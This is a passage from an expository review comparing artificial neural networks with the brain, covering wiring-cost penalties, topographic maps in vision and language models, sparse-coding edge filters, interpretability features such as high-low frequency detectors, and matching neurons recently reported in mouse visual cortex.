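The penalty also affected the networks' dynamics. The distance between two units is the same in both directions, so the penalty treats both directions alike and pushes the weights towards symmetry. A symmetric weight matrix has only real eigenvalues, which roughly means that patterns of activity grow or fade without rotating into one another. As expected, Sheeran and colleagues found that the eigenvalues moved towards the real line as the penalty increased. This shift may make the networks less like brains, whose activity oscillates a great deal.

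In the Cambridge study, the features appeared together only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. A very weak penalty changes little, and a very strong one stops the network from learning. Outside that range, one feature can appear without the others, which makes it harder to treat them all as consequences of the same penalty. Evolution may have put brains in a similar range, but the researchers set the networks' penalty strength, γ, by hand, so it counts among the conditions they supplied.

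### Networks with the brain's own geometry

In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, a preprint of August 2026, Beyh, Kim and colleagues placed units at the positions of real brain regions instead of in a 5 × 5 × 4 box. Each of the 100 units represented one region of the left half of the human cortex. The network had to hold a stimulus in memory and respond only when one of three later stimuli matched it.

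They compared three designs, with 100 networks of each:

| Design | Final accuracy | Training steps to reach stable performance | Prediction of brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial constraint | 92% | 4,019 | At chance |
| Input only to visual regions, output only from association regions | 74% | 21,150 | At chance |
| The same, plus brain geometry | 76% | 11,729 | 5.54 standard deviations above chance |

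Restricting where signals enter and leave the network cut accuracy from 92% to 74%, as the middle row shows. Adding brain geometry did not reduce accuracy further, since it was then 76%, and it made learning faster.

The geometry penalty adds one minus the correlation between the network's weights and a table of how close the regions are. Unlike the Cambridge penalty, it does not penalise length itself, so a network can keep a few long connections with little penalty as long as closer regions have stronger connections overall.

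To compare the networks with brains, Beyh and colleagues took the five strongest patterns in each network's activity and calculated how much of the variation in 100 people's fMRI scans these patterns could account for. The people were doing a different memory task from the networks, and the scans were not used in training. The chance level is the result from random sets of five patterns.

Brain activity varies smoothly from region to region, so any network with smooth activity will match it to some degree. To control for this, the researchers rotated the geometry over the cortical surface, which kept its smoothness but gave regions the wrong positions. They trained five networks on each of 200 such arrangements. On average, these networks still predicted the scans 3.42 standard deviations above chance, but no arrangement did as well as the real one. Much of the match therefore comes from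 smoothness, and the rest comes from the regions' actual positions.

Another test separated the effect of the networks' geometry from that of the task. When the researchers fed noise into the trained networks, much of the activity that predicted brain scans remained. The part common to noise and task input scored 3.79, the part unique to the task scored 1.97, and the part unique to noise scored no better than chance. Most of the activity that resembles human memory activity would therefore occur even if the networks had nothing to remember. The task adds to the resemblance, but less than the headline result suggests.

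The networks also recovered much of the cortex's main hierarchy, which runs from regions for sensing and movement to regions for abstract thought. Their activity patterns explained 49% of the variation along it, compared with 4% for each of the other designs and 68% for the fMRI data themselves. Beyh and colleagues stress that they never gave the networks this hierarchy, but they did use visual regions for input and default-mode regions for output, which lie near its opposite ends. Given those endpoints and strong connections between neighbours, a gradient is not very surprising. The endpoints alone weren't sufficient, though, because the middle design had the same ones and no gradient.

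Hubs formed among the regions that neither received input nor produced output, and they connected preferentially to one another. Local clustering, links between modules and the average length of the strongest connections also increased. These changes were fastest before the networks had mastered the task, so the structure may have helped them learn it. Networks without geometry also developed clusters and links between them early on, but largely lost them. The timing is suggestive, but testing whether the structure helps learning would require silencing particular connections, which the researchers leave to future work.

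### Accurate networks without modules

If modules and hubs help with the task, networks that have them should perform better than networks that don't. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*. They used data from a mouse in which other researchers had recorded the activity of neurons in visual cortex, then traced the same cells' connections under an electron microscope. They took real cell positions from these data and based the starting weights on correlations between the neurons' activity.

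They trained eleven kinds of network, with 312 units in each network and 20 runs per kind. One of their three tasks was the Cambridge maze task. Some networks had the Cambridge penalty, while others had a distance penalty and a separate term that pulled the overall distribution of communicability towards the one measured in the mouse.

| Starting weights | Positions | Communicability term | Accuracy on the maze task | Resulting wiring |
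|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | None | 0.625 | Weakly modular, not small-world |
| Random | Grid | Cambridge | 0.624 | Small-world |
| Random | Mouse | Cambridge | 0.628 | Strongly modular and small-world |
| Mouse activity | Mouse | Cambridge | 0.917 | Strongly modular and small-world |
| Mouse activity | Mouse | Matched to mouse | 0.985 | Weakly modular, not small-world |

The network in the third row had modules and small-world wiring but did no better than a plain network. The network in the fifth row had neither feature and was the most accurate of all eleven. Brain-like wiring was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, at least on this task.

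Real positions did help on the other two tasks. With random starting weights and the Cambridge penalty, networks with mouse positions reached 0.812 on a task of judging noisy stimuli and 0.939 on one that required responding or holding back. Grid networks and plain networks stayed near chance level, about 0.50, on both.

The largest gain came from the starting weights. Shuffling them among pairs of units did not reduce performance, so the exact correspondence with the mouse's neurons can't matter much. But performance did fall when the same pairs stayed connected and their weights were redrawn from the same overall distribution. Shakiba and colleagues conclude that the values contain useful structure beyond their distribution. That is hard to reconcile with the shuffling result, and it remains unclear how much of the benefit has to do with cortex.

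Hubs also took different forms. In the networks with mouse-derived starting weights, highly connected units tended to connect to weakly connected ones, while in the networks of Beyh and colleagues, hubs tended to connect to one another. Both patterns are "brain-like" in some loose sense, but they are different ways of organising a network.

The grid version of the Cambridge penalty reached an accuracy of only 0.624, whereas Sheeran and colleagues worked with networks that scored above 90% on the same task. Network size may explain the difference. In *Paying the Price for Reach*, Aslan and Nitschke (2025) trained networks of 50, 100 and 200 units to decide which foods are safe in which season, using the same kind of penalty at strengths from 0.01 to 0.25. All three sizes could exceed 90% accuracy, and a stronger penalty gave shorter connections, more modularity and greater small-worldness.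 But the 200-unit networks lost accuracy more sharply as the penalty increased. They were most accurate at a strength of 0.01, while the 100-unit networks were most accurate at 0.05.

Aslan and Nitschke recommend penalty strengths between 0.05 and 0.10 as a compromise between structure and performance. This range shouldn't be applied to other networks, because the penalty is a sum over all connections. A larger network has many more of them, spread over a wider grid, so the same strength has a different effect. Their experiment also varied only network size and penalty strength. It had no matching set of networks penalised for weights but not for distance, so its results can't separate the effect of distance on modularity from the effect of penalising weights.

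### Wiring costs as a tool for reading networks

Whether a network's modules resemble the brain's may not matter to someone who wants to understand what the network has learned. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark took this view in 2023 when they introduced brain-inspired modular training. Much like the Cambridge penalty, the method gives units positions and penalises long connections, but it is meant to produce a network whose parts a person can see on a diagram.

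Gradient descent can weaken a long connection, but it can't move the units at its ends closer together. The method therefore also swaps units within a layer, along with their weights, when a swap would shorten the wiring. This only reorders the units, so it doesn't change what the network computes. If an ordinary network has to calculate two unrelated quantities from two separate sets of inputs, the units for both are mixed together in a diagram of the network. After this training they tend to form two branches, and a reader can see that the quantities are independent.

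Liu, Khona and colleagues, in *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, then took the method back to neuroscience. They started from multi-task networks like the one Yang and Wang describe. The functional clusters in these networks had no spatial arrangement, whereas the brain's functional groups occupy particular places. With the method, units with similar functions became neighbours and connected strongly to one another.

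Given the lattice example, it is not very surprising that the clusters formed in particular places. Their practical benefit is that they give researchers a candidate part of the network to ablate, to see which tasks suffer. Researchers still need to run that test, because a tidy cluster could carry information that the network doesn't use, like the colour signals in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, and its tidiness might make people less inclined to check.

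Both projects used networks small enough for a person to look at most of the connections. Language models have billions of weights, so the results may not extend to them. Shortening a network's connections also does not guarantee that it will learn concepts a human would recognise.

### Paying to use a larger expert

Training can penalise a network for things other than distance. In 2025 Jack Cook and colleagues, including Achterberg and Akarca, studied penalties on whole parts of a network in *Brain-like processing pathways form in models with heterogeneous experts*. An expert is a smaller network inside a larger one, and a router sets how much each expert contributes to processing a given input. Some experts could do more complex computations than others.

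That alone did not produce stable pathways that sent easy tasks to simple experts and hard tasks to complex ones. Consistent pathways appeared only after Cook and colleagues penalised the use of complex experts, reduced that penalty while performance was poor, and randomly removed experts during training. The resulting model shifted work between simple and complex experts in a way that they compare to the brain's use of cortical and subcortical systems.

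The second ingredient partly produces this result by itself, because reducing the penalty on complex experts whenever the network is doing badly makes them easier to use for hard tasks. The pathways are therefore better evidence of what such penalties can do than of how the brain came to divide its work. Like the plain-penalty baseline in the Cambridge study, the failed version provides a useful comparison. Without it, one could easily have attributed the pathways to the differences between the experts.

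## Topographic maps in artificial networks

The Cambridge networks had 100 units in a box, and those that carried information about the goal ended up close together. In a *topographic map*, neighbouring units or neurons respond to similar things. Visual cortex has several such maps, from the orientation columns of V1 to the face patches in later visual areas. Networks that recognise photographs or predict text can also form them, in layers of up to 200,000 units, but researchers must first define which units are neighbours.

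Units in a convolutional layer are neighbours only in that they respond to nearby parts of the image, and units in other ordinary layers lack even that relationship. To produce a topographic map, a researcher has to give every unit a position on a flat sheet and make distance on the sheet affect training. With positions alone, a plot of the units' preferences would look random, even if the network had learned its task well.

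### Neighbours that respond alike

Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, approximated the cost of wiring with an extra learning rule and obtained category maps like those of monkey inferotemporal cortex. In 2024 Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, extended the approach to early and late visual areas in a single model, also called a TDANN. They started from ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and gave its layers sheets the size of the matching areas of human cortex. The V1 sheet, for example, measures about 13 cm². They then added a spatial loss to each layer:

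SL = 1 − Corr(r, D), with D = 1/(d + 1)

For every pair of units in a small neighbourhood, r is the correlation between their responses across images, and d is the distance between the units. Corr measures whether closer pairs tend to have more similar responses. For example, if three pairs are at distances of 1, 3 and 9, D is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. If their responses correlate at 0.8, 0.3 and 0, the loss is 0 because r increases linearly with D. Correlations of 0.4, 0.15 and 0 also give a loss of 0, because they too increase linearly with D. Swapping the first example's 0.8 and 0, so that the most distant pair has the most similar responses, raises the loss to 1.96.

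Training minimises a task loss plus 0.25 times the spatial loss summed over layers. The task loss needs no labels. It uses contrastive learning, in which the network learns to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same photograph and differently to different photographs.

A convolutional network uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so a change that makes one unit more like its neighbours also changes many distant units. As a result, most arrangements of units could probably never become smooth. Margalit and colleagues therefore chose the positions using an ordinary network that they trained first. They placed its units according to the part of the image they respond to, then swapped random pairs of units within a neighbourhood, undoing any swap that made nearby units respond less alike to striped patterns. They tried 500 swaps in each of 10,000 neighbourhoods. Finally,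 they froze the positions, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network again with both losses.

The researchers also supplied these positions, which came from another trained network's responses to oriented stripes. The positions may explain part of the result. Networks trained without the spatial loss, which seem to have kept the prearranged positions, had smoothness scores of 0.28 to 0.39, compared with 0.68 for macaque V1. Networks with random weights and random positions scored 0.03 to 0.04.

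### Neighbours with similar weights

Weight sharing is hard to defend in a model of how maps form, because a brain can't copy a change at one synapse to thousands of others across the cortex. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) removed it in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*. In their all-topographic network (All-TNN), each unit receives input from a small part of the layer below and learns its own weights. Units with the same input region form a small square (64 of them would make an 8 × 8 block), and the squares join into one sheet with no need for prior shuffling.

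The spatial loss compares each unit's weights with those of the units to its right and below it. In the 2023 preprint it is, for each layer,

L_S = α × average of ½ [cosdist(w, w_right) + cosdist(w, w_below)]

The cosine distance between two sets of weights is 0 if they have the same pattern, whatever their overall size, and 1 if their patterns are unrelated. The factor α sets how strongly smoothness counts. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness*, also compare weights, because they argue that a loss based on similarity of activity lacks a biological basis.

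Lu and colleagues trained the All-TNN to name objects from 565 categories. They compared it with a convolutional network and with a locally connected network that was identical to the All-TNN but lacked the smoothness loss. The convolutional network was right 43.2% of the time, the locally connected one 36.9%, and the All-TNN 36.0% with α at 10. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from giving up weight sharing, and about one percentage point came from smoothness. In the TDANN, which keeps weight sharing, the spatial loss reduced accuracy from 48.5% to 43.9%.

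The locally connected network is the more useful comparison because it was trained on the same images and task as the All-TNN, but without the smoothness loss. Its orientation preferences had a salt-and-pepper layout, as in rodents, while the All-TNN developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels, and clusters of units that responded most strongly to faces, places or tools. Training on natural images and a task was therefore not enough to produce these maps.

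### Maps fitted after training

A topographic map can also be made without changing how the network is trained. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) fitted a self-organising map to the representation of a trained network, using Kohonen's principle that neighbouring map units learn together. The map separated animate from inanimate things and large objects from small ones, and it had regions selective for faces and scenes.

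The network had no spatial constraint during training, so the differences between faces, scenes and other objects must already have been in its representation. The fitted map only spread them out on a surface. Doshi and Konkle take this as support for the view that the brain's face and scene areas could be parts of one smooth map of objects rather than separately specified modules.

Such maps don't necessarily match the cortex in detail. Margalit and colleagues built an approximate version of this kind of model and found about the right number of category patches, but they were much too large. They caution that an exact copy of the earlier models might do better. Patch size in a self-organising map also depends on how wide a neighbourhood of units learns together, which the researcher chooses.

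### Scoring a map

*Moran's I* is a standard measure of whether neighbouring points have similar values:

I = (N/W) × Σ_ij w_ij (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄) ÷ Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²

Here x_i is the selectivity of unit i, x̄ is the average over all N units, w_ij is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all w_ij. Four units in a row with values 1, 1, −1, −1 score 0.33, while the alternating order 1, −1, 1, −1 scores −1. A large random map scores close to 0. The score is the same whether a value of 1 means "prefers faces" or "prefers teapots", so it does not measure what the map represents.

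Margalit and colleagues instead plot how much two units' preferences differ against the distance between them. Their smoothness score is the rise from the nearest pairs to the peak of the curve, divided by the value for the nearest pairs. The macaque's score of 0.68 means that the nearest pairs of neurons differ about 60% as much as pairs at the peak. A higher score isn't necessarily more brain-like, since a self-organising map with hand-picked features scored 0.92 for orientation, making it smoother than the macaque's cortex.

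To find pinwheels, a program goes once around each point and adds up the changes in preferred orientation. A total of half a turn marks a pinwheel. Researchers usually average neighbouring units first, which can create pinwheels even when the units' preferences are random. If each preference is drawn as an arrow, the arrows average to zero at scattered points, and the average direction rotates around those points.

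*Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) extends the method to MT, a visual area for motion. A network trained with a contrastive loss and a spatial loss developed patches of similar preferred direction with pinwheels between them. The researchers smoothed the map before counting pinwheels, to imitate the blur of optical imaging. This makes the comparison with brain data fair, but the pinwheels are evidence of learning only if comparison networks have fewer after the same smoothing. Margalit and colleagues also averaged nearby units, but they discarded places where the units disagreed strongly, which probably helps explain why they found no pinwheels in untrained networks.

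Researchers identify category patches by calculating how much more strongly each unit responds to one category, such as faces, than to everything else, and keeping connected regions above a cut-off. The patches they find therefore depend on the cut-off. Margalit and colleagues set it at 4 for human brain scans, 2 for the TDANN and 10 for the self-organising map, and used different amounts of smoothing. They found no significant difference between the TDANN and people in the number or size of patches, but choosing the cut-off separately for each model weakens this evidence that the TDANN matches the brain.

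### What smoothness leaves open

The spatial loss rewards smoothness, so a smooth map mainly confirms that training worked. A match to cortex is more informative when a map without the matching feature could have had an equally low loss. For example, a map in which orientation changed steadily from left to right across the sheet would be smooth and contain every orientation, but it would have no pinwheels.

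The table compares the TDANN with macaque V1 (upper four rows) and human ventral temporal cortex (lower two). The overlap score is 1 if units selective for the two categories are most common in the same places, 0.5 if there is no relationship, and 0 if units selective for one category are most common where those selective for the other are least common.

| Property | TDANN | Cortex | Directly rewarded? |
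|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of orientation map | 0.64–0.83 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Share of units sharply tuned to orientation | 20–31% | 45% | No |
| Pinwheels per squared column spacing | 2.0–2.3 | About 3.1 | No |
| Distance between columns | About 3.5 mm | About 1 mm | No |
| Overlap of face and body units | 0.63–0.71 | 0.66–0.72 | No |
| Overlap of face and place units | 0.14–0.26 | 0.40–0.45 | No |

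The closest matches are in smoothness, which the spatial loss rewards, and in the overlap of face and body units, which it doesn't. The pinwheel density is about two thirds of the monkey's, though networks without the spatial loss reached a density of only 0.2 to 0.8. The columns are spaced far too widely, partly because the sheets are the size of human cortex, and adding units can reduce the spacing. The spatial loss worsened the match in sharp tuning. Without it, 35% to 50% of units were sharply tuned, close to the monkey's 45%.

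The overlap of faces and bodies probably comes largely from what the network learned regardless of layout. Margalit and colleagues compared which categories evoke similar selectivity patterns in models and people. Agreement with people was 0.65 to 0.68 for networks without the spatial loss and 0.69 to 0.73 for the TDANN, so even a network with no map represents the categories in a fairly human way. Once smoothness places similar units side by side, face and body units should end up near each other. This is much the same reasoning as Doshi and Konkle's, and it makes the patches more interesting as evidence about the learned representation than about spatial layout.

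TDANNs trained on noise or simple artificial patterns still developed V1-like maps, but not the category maps of higher visual cortex. Face patches therefore depend on the training images, while an orientation map is poor evidence that a network has learned much about the visual world.

The importance of the training task is less clear. With the same spatial weight, TDANNs trained on category labels developed no patches, and Margalit and colleagues conclude that learning without labels is critical. But All-TNNs formed category clusters whether they were trained with or without labels, so label-free learning may be necessary only in the TDANN, or only at the spatial weight of 0.25.

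Margalit and colleagues also selected that weight by comparing models with brain data, including pinwheel density and patch count. It is impressive that one value suits several measures in two brain areas, but agreement on those measures isn't a new prediction.

Other mismatches are harder to remove by tuning. The TDANN has patches for general objects, which human ventral temporal cortex lacks, and a large central place patch with face patches on either side. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, TDANNs reproduced the division between animate and inanimate things in ventral cortex, but not the layout of lateral cortex, where position depends on how strongly an object is associated with action. One possible reason is that the networks were trained only on photographs, without physically interacting with objects.

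In the All-TNN, units near the centre of the sheet had varied orientation preferences, while those towards the edge were more alike. The smoothness loss treats all positions equally, so Lu and colleagues suspected that the pattern came from the training photographs, whose useful detail was mostly in the middle. When they shifted every training image 30 pixels towards the bottom right, the varied region moved in the same direction.

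### Whether the layout is used

A TDANN uses its units' positions only to compute the training loss, so shuffling them after training would not change the network's outputs. The layout has no functional role of its own, but it can still affect which weights the network learns through the loss. Individual units of the TDANN matched individual points in human brain scans better than units of non-spatial networks did. This advantage disappeared when researchers predicted the responses of monkey neurons from weighted combinations of many units.

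The layout could still matter for a physical brain. Margalit and colleagues estimated the length of fibre needed to connect the active regions of neighbouring layers, and found that a stronger spatial loss reduced it. Clustering shortened these connections even without the penalty on long connections that produced clusters in the wiring-cost networks. Lu and colleagues estimated energy use from unit activity and found that the All-TNN, with α at 10, used 36% less than the locally connected network.

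Switching off a quarter of the All-TNN's units reduced its accuracy from 35.9% to 10.2% when the units came from regions with varied orientation preferences, and to 29.1% when they came from uniform regions. The network relies more on the varied regions, as expected, since a unit with many near-copies is easy to replace. This test doesn't show whether the network needs its face clusters to recognise faces.

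Lu and colleagues compared the models' behaviour with that of 30 people, who named objects that flashed for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 places on a screen. People recognise some objects better in some places, and the researchers correlated these patterns of accuracy with the models'. The correlation was 0.31 for the All-TNN, 0.24 for the locally connected network and 0.10 for the convolutional network, compared with about 0.87 for a perfect model. Separate weights at each location therefore account for much of the improvement over the convolutional network, and smoothness adds some more.

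A stricter version of the test is based only on how the pattern differs between kinds of object. The label-trained All-TNN scored 0.19 and the locally connected network 0.08. But an All-TNN trained without labels, which had largely similar maps, scored −0.01. A brain-like map is evidently not enough to produce this part of human behaviour.

### Maps in language models

Researchers have applied similar methods beyond standard vision models. *TDSNNs* (2025) describes spiking networks with smoother maps of spatial frequency and colour than their non-topographic counterparts. Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025) modelled hearing in *End-to-end Topographic Auditory Models Replicate Signatures of Human Auditory Cortex*, because earlier auditory models had no spatial layout to compare with the brain's.

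Language is a more difficult case because a layer of a language model lacks even the partial map of a convolutional layer. A word's place in a sentence doesn't correspond to any place among the units. *TopoLM* (2024) follows the TDANN approach, combining next-word prediction with a smoothness loss on the units. The units formed clusters, which the researchers compare with those in the brain's language network and describe as brain-like.

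The smoothness loss made some clustering inevitable. Brain scans also add smoothness, because each measured point averages over many neurons. The comparison is therefore most informative about whether the model groups the same kinds of words or sentences as people's brains do. As with faces and bodies, a network could already represent these groupings before any loss arranged them in space.

*Topoformer* (2025) connects units on the sheet locally instead of using a smoothness loss. A unit's position therefore affects which signals it receives, and the trained units couldn't be shuffled without also changing the wiring rule. The paper applies this method to BERT, an older transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Every layer developed a topographic organisation, without a significant loss in task performance.

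*TopoNets* (2025) tests a single spatial loss on convolutional networks, vision transformers and small language models. In a ResNet-18 trained to name objects, the loss produced about as much smoothness as earlier methods but substantially higher accuracy, so at least some of the accuracy lost in earlier topographic models was avoidable. Most of the language models were also smoother than the Topoformers used for comparison, even in the layers where Topoformers impose their layout. However, a smoother map isn't necessarily closer to the brain's, as the self-organising map with a score of 0.92 showed for vision.

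### Predicting the effects of stimulation

Topographic models can help predict the effects of electrical stimulation, which ordinary networks can't easily do. Current from an electrode spreads to nearby neurons, so predicting its effect requires knowing which neurons are neighbours.

Margalit and colleagues simulated brain stimulation in the TDANN. Activating a face patch in one layer produced localised activity in a face patch in the next, as stimulation does in monkeys. They also simulated a visual prosthesis by blurring the activity that a picture evokes and then searching for an image that would produce the blurred pattern. Stimulating early visual areas was enough for a sharp image when the stimulation was precise, but when it was coarse, adding higher areas improved the image. These are predictions about what a person would see, and nobody had yet tested them in people.

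*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) applied the approach to living animals. The researchers trained TDANNs and froze their weights, then recorded from electrode arrays in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys viewing 4,000 computer-generated images. They used the recorded responses to match places on the model's sheet to places on the implants. According to the paper's title, stimulation guided by the model steered the monkeys' visual behaviour.

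This is stronger evidence than a similar-looking map, because the model has to predict the result of an intervention. But it doesn't show that the monkey's map formed in the same way as the model's, since the researchers used recordings from the same implants to match the two. A useful comparison would be a network with the same units in shuffled positions, matched to the implants by the same procedure. If it predicted the monkeys' choices equally well, the success would be due to the units' tuning, not their layout.

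## Single units tuned like neurons

A network with no layout can still have units tuned like neurons. The best-understood example is the edge filter. Among V1's orientation-tuned neurons, *simple cells* need light and dark on particular sides of the edge, while *complex cells* tolerate shifts in where they fall.

### Edge filters from sparse coding

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained filters like simple cells from a model that had no task except to describe photographs economically. The model approximates a small image patch I as a sum of filters φ_i, each multiplied by a coefficient a_i that acts as a unit's activity. Training minimises

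E = Σ_pixels (I − Σ_i a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ_i S(a_i/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, where λ sets its weight, σ is a scaling constant and S(x) can be log(1 + x²). With σ at 1, a single coefficient of 1 adds 0.69 to the sum of S values. Two coefficients of 0.71 have the same total energy (the sum of their squares) but add 0.81. The penalty therefore favours descriptions in which a few coefficients account for most of the energy, which is what *sparse* means here.

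Olshausen and Field evened out the strength of coarse and fine detail in ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest, then cut them into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They started 192 filters at random values. For each patch, the algorithm held the filters fixed and found coefficients that reconstructed the patch accurately while keeping few of them active. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the filters to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 patches, most filters were small, oriented edge detectors at various scales. An edge changes many pixels, so describing it pixel by pixel takes many active coefficients, while one elongated filter at the right place and angle can represent most of it.

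The filters approximately matched simple cells. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells, and covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (the fineness of detail), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells.

The same paper also makes it possible to separate what the objective contributed from what the photographs contributed:

| Method | Images | Learned filters |
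|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Photographs | Spread over the whole patch, mostly unlike neurons |
| Principal component analysis | Noise with the photographs' mix of coarse and fine detail | Same as above |
| Sparse coding | Photographs | Small oriented edges |
| Sparse coding | Random scattered pixels | Single pixels |
| Sparse coding | Sums of a few striped gratings | Gratings |

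Principal component analysis finds the directions in which patches vary most. It depends only on how pairs of pixels vary together, so it gives the same result for a landscape as for edgeless noise with the same pairwise correlations. In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) argue that many of the important regularities in natural images involve more than two pixels at a time. Edge filters therefore required both photographs and the penalty on activity, which yields pixels or gratings when the images consist of those. The objective makes the algorithm look for parts that seldom occur together, and in photographs those parts are edges.

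Other objectives lead to the same filters. Independent component analysis finds filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, and Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reported in 1997 that it also learns edge filters from natural scenes. The first layer of AlexNet, the image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012, learned oriented edge filters and patches of colour, although the network was trained only to label objects. Because a penalty on activity, a search for independence and a labelling task all produce edge filters, finding them in a network reveals a good deal about its training images but very little about the objective that led it to learn them.

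### Features found by taking networks apart

Olshausen and Field could view each of their filters directly as a small picture. A unit several layers into a network can't be viewed this way, so researchers have to infer what it detects. Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, did this for 15 units in one layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to name objects. These units, which the researchers had not expected to find, respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse or blurred patterns on the other.

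The researchers first used an algorithm to generate synthetic images, starting from random noise and changing the pixels to raise one unit's activity. The images always had fine texture next to smooth areas, even when the algorithm also had to make them differ from one another. The researchers then looked up the photographs that activated the unit most. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird. Others showed a change of texture within one object, such as between the brushed metal and the shiny screen of a music player, so the units don't just detect the outlines of objects. Finally, they drew patterns with different frequencies on the two sides and varied both the angle and the ratio of the frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

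Each step makes up for a weakness of the others. An optimised image shows what can drive a unit, but it may not resemble anything real. Photographs are realistic, but blur and object boundaries tend to occur together in them. Drawn patterns can vary one without the other, but they test only the variables the researcher thought of.

Schubert and colleagues then traced the circuit. The strongest incoming weights of every detector came from the same two groups of units, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse patterns, both at almost any angle. Fine-pattern units on the left and coarse-pattern units on the right excite a detector for a vertical transition, and the reverse arrangement inhibits it. Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. This is evidence that the next layer uses the detectors, but it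 is based on the size of weights, and ablating the detectors would be a more direct test.

Similar units appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. These networks were all trained, so the comparison shows that the feature appears in different architectures, but it includes no network without the feature.

*Curve detectors*, which respond to a curved line at a particular angle, were less of a surprise because physiologists had already found such tuning in animals. Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied them in InceptionV1 with the same combination of methods in 2020 and 2021. They also set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the algorithm they had traced. The hand-made units responded to curves much as the trained ones did, which is a strong check on their explanation of how the units work.

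Some units respond to one concept across photographs, drawings and words. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues described a unit in CLIP, an OpenAI network that learns to match pictures with captions, that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". They compared such units to neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues had reported in 2005, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The evidence for the CLIP units came mainly from images optimised to activate them and from the pictures that activated them most. Goh and colleagues didn't trace a full circuit. They also found that written words can override what a picture shows. When an apple had a handwritten "iPod" note on it, CLIP labelled it an iPod. This shows that the network uses its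 responses to text, but not how much any one unit contributes. CLIP learned much of the link between words and pictures from the captions.

### A network feature reported later in mice

Neuroscientists described curve-detecting neurons and concept cells before researchers found similar units in artificial networks, but high-low frequency detectors were found in networks first. Five years later, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported V1 neurons with a similar preference.

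Researchers recorded thousands of neurons in awake mice viewing 5,100 photographs. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to design 20 images per neuron. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible, while each still drove the modelled neuron to at least 85% of its response to its best image. The next day, the researchers showed the images to the same mice. On average, the neurons reached 75% of their response to the best image, somewhat below the prediction.

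Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts, one that needed a fixed pattern and one that responded to any crop from a certain texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it, which evoked 86% of the response to the original 20 images. Images built as if the whole receptive field were texture evoked only 31%. In about three quarters of neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part.

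In a further test, which gave the closest parallel with the network, the researchers filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes. Among the modelled V1 neurons, 99.1% responded most to an image containing a boundary, and most of these preferred a boundary where the stripes differed in frequency. By contrast, 83.3% of simulated simple cells and 75% of simulated complex cells preferred uniform stripes. The researchers ran this test entirely in the fitted model, which was itself a convolutional network. Recordings from the mice confirmed the two-part structure, but the near-universal preference for boundaries depends on the model's predictions being accurate for images the mice never saw.

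The two features also differ. Schubert and colleagues describe both sides of their detectors in terms of frequency, with nearly symmetric weights, while the mouse neurons combine a flexible side with a rigid one. No one has traced a circuit in the mouse like the one in InceptionV1, but Ding and colleagues used an existing wiring map to show that V1 neurons tend to connect to neurons with more flexible preferences. Their index of flexibility rose by an average of 0.16 across connected pairs and 0.14 across pairs that ran close together without connecting, and the data covered only 19 sending neurons. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, says in a University of Göttingen press release that such signals are precisely the kind needed to separate an object from its background. That is plausible, but the study does not test whether mice rely on these neurons to see objects.

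This is hard to count as a successful prediction. Schubert and colleagues speculated that frequency detection might be common in natural vision too, but they named no species, brain area or expected share of neurons. Ding and colleagues drew the comparison only in their discussion, after the tuning was known. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, they suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". They dropped that claim from the published abstract, and in the discussion they said only that the feature may be common to both.

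The order matters because researchers can choose among many comparisons after seeing the results. Suppose a catalogue lists 50 network features, and each has a 5% chance of resembling something in mouse cortex by luck. The chance of at least one resemblance is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If someone names one feature before the recording, the chance of a lucky match is only 5%. The 5% is invented and the features wouldn't be independent, but naming one feature first still makes a lucky match much less likely. A prediction also fixes beforehand what would count as failure. Ding and colleagues reduced one source of bias, because their method didn't assume a preference for frequency boundaries. A stronger test would be to predict what share of V1 neurons in monkeys should prefer such boundaries, and by how much, and then record from them.

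### Several features in the same units

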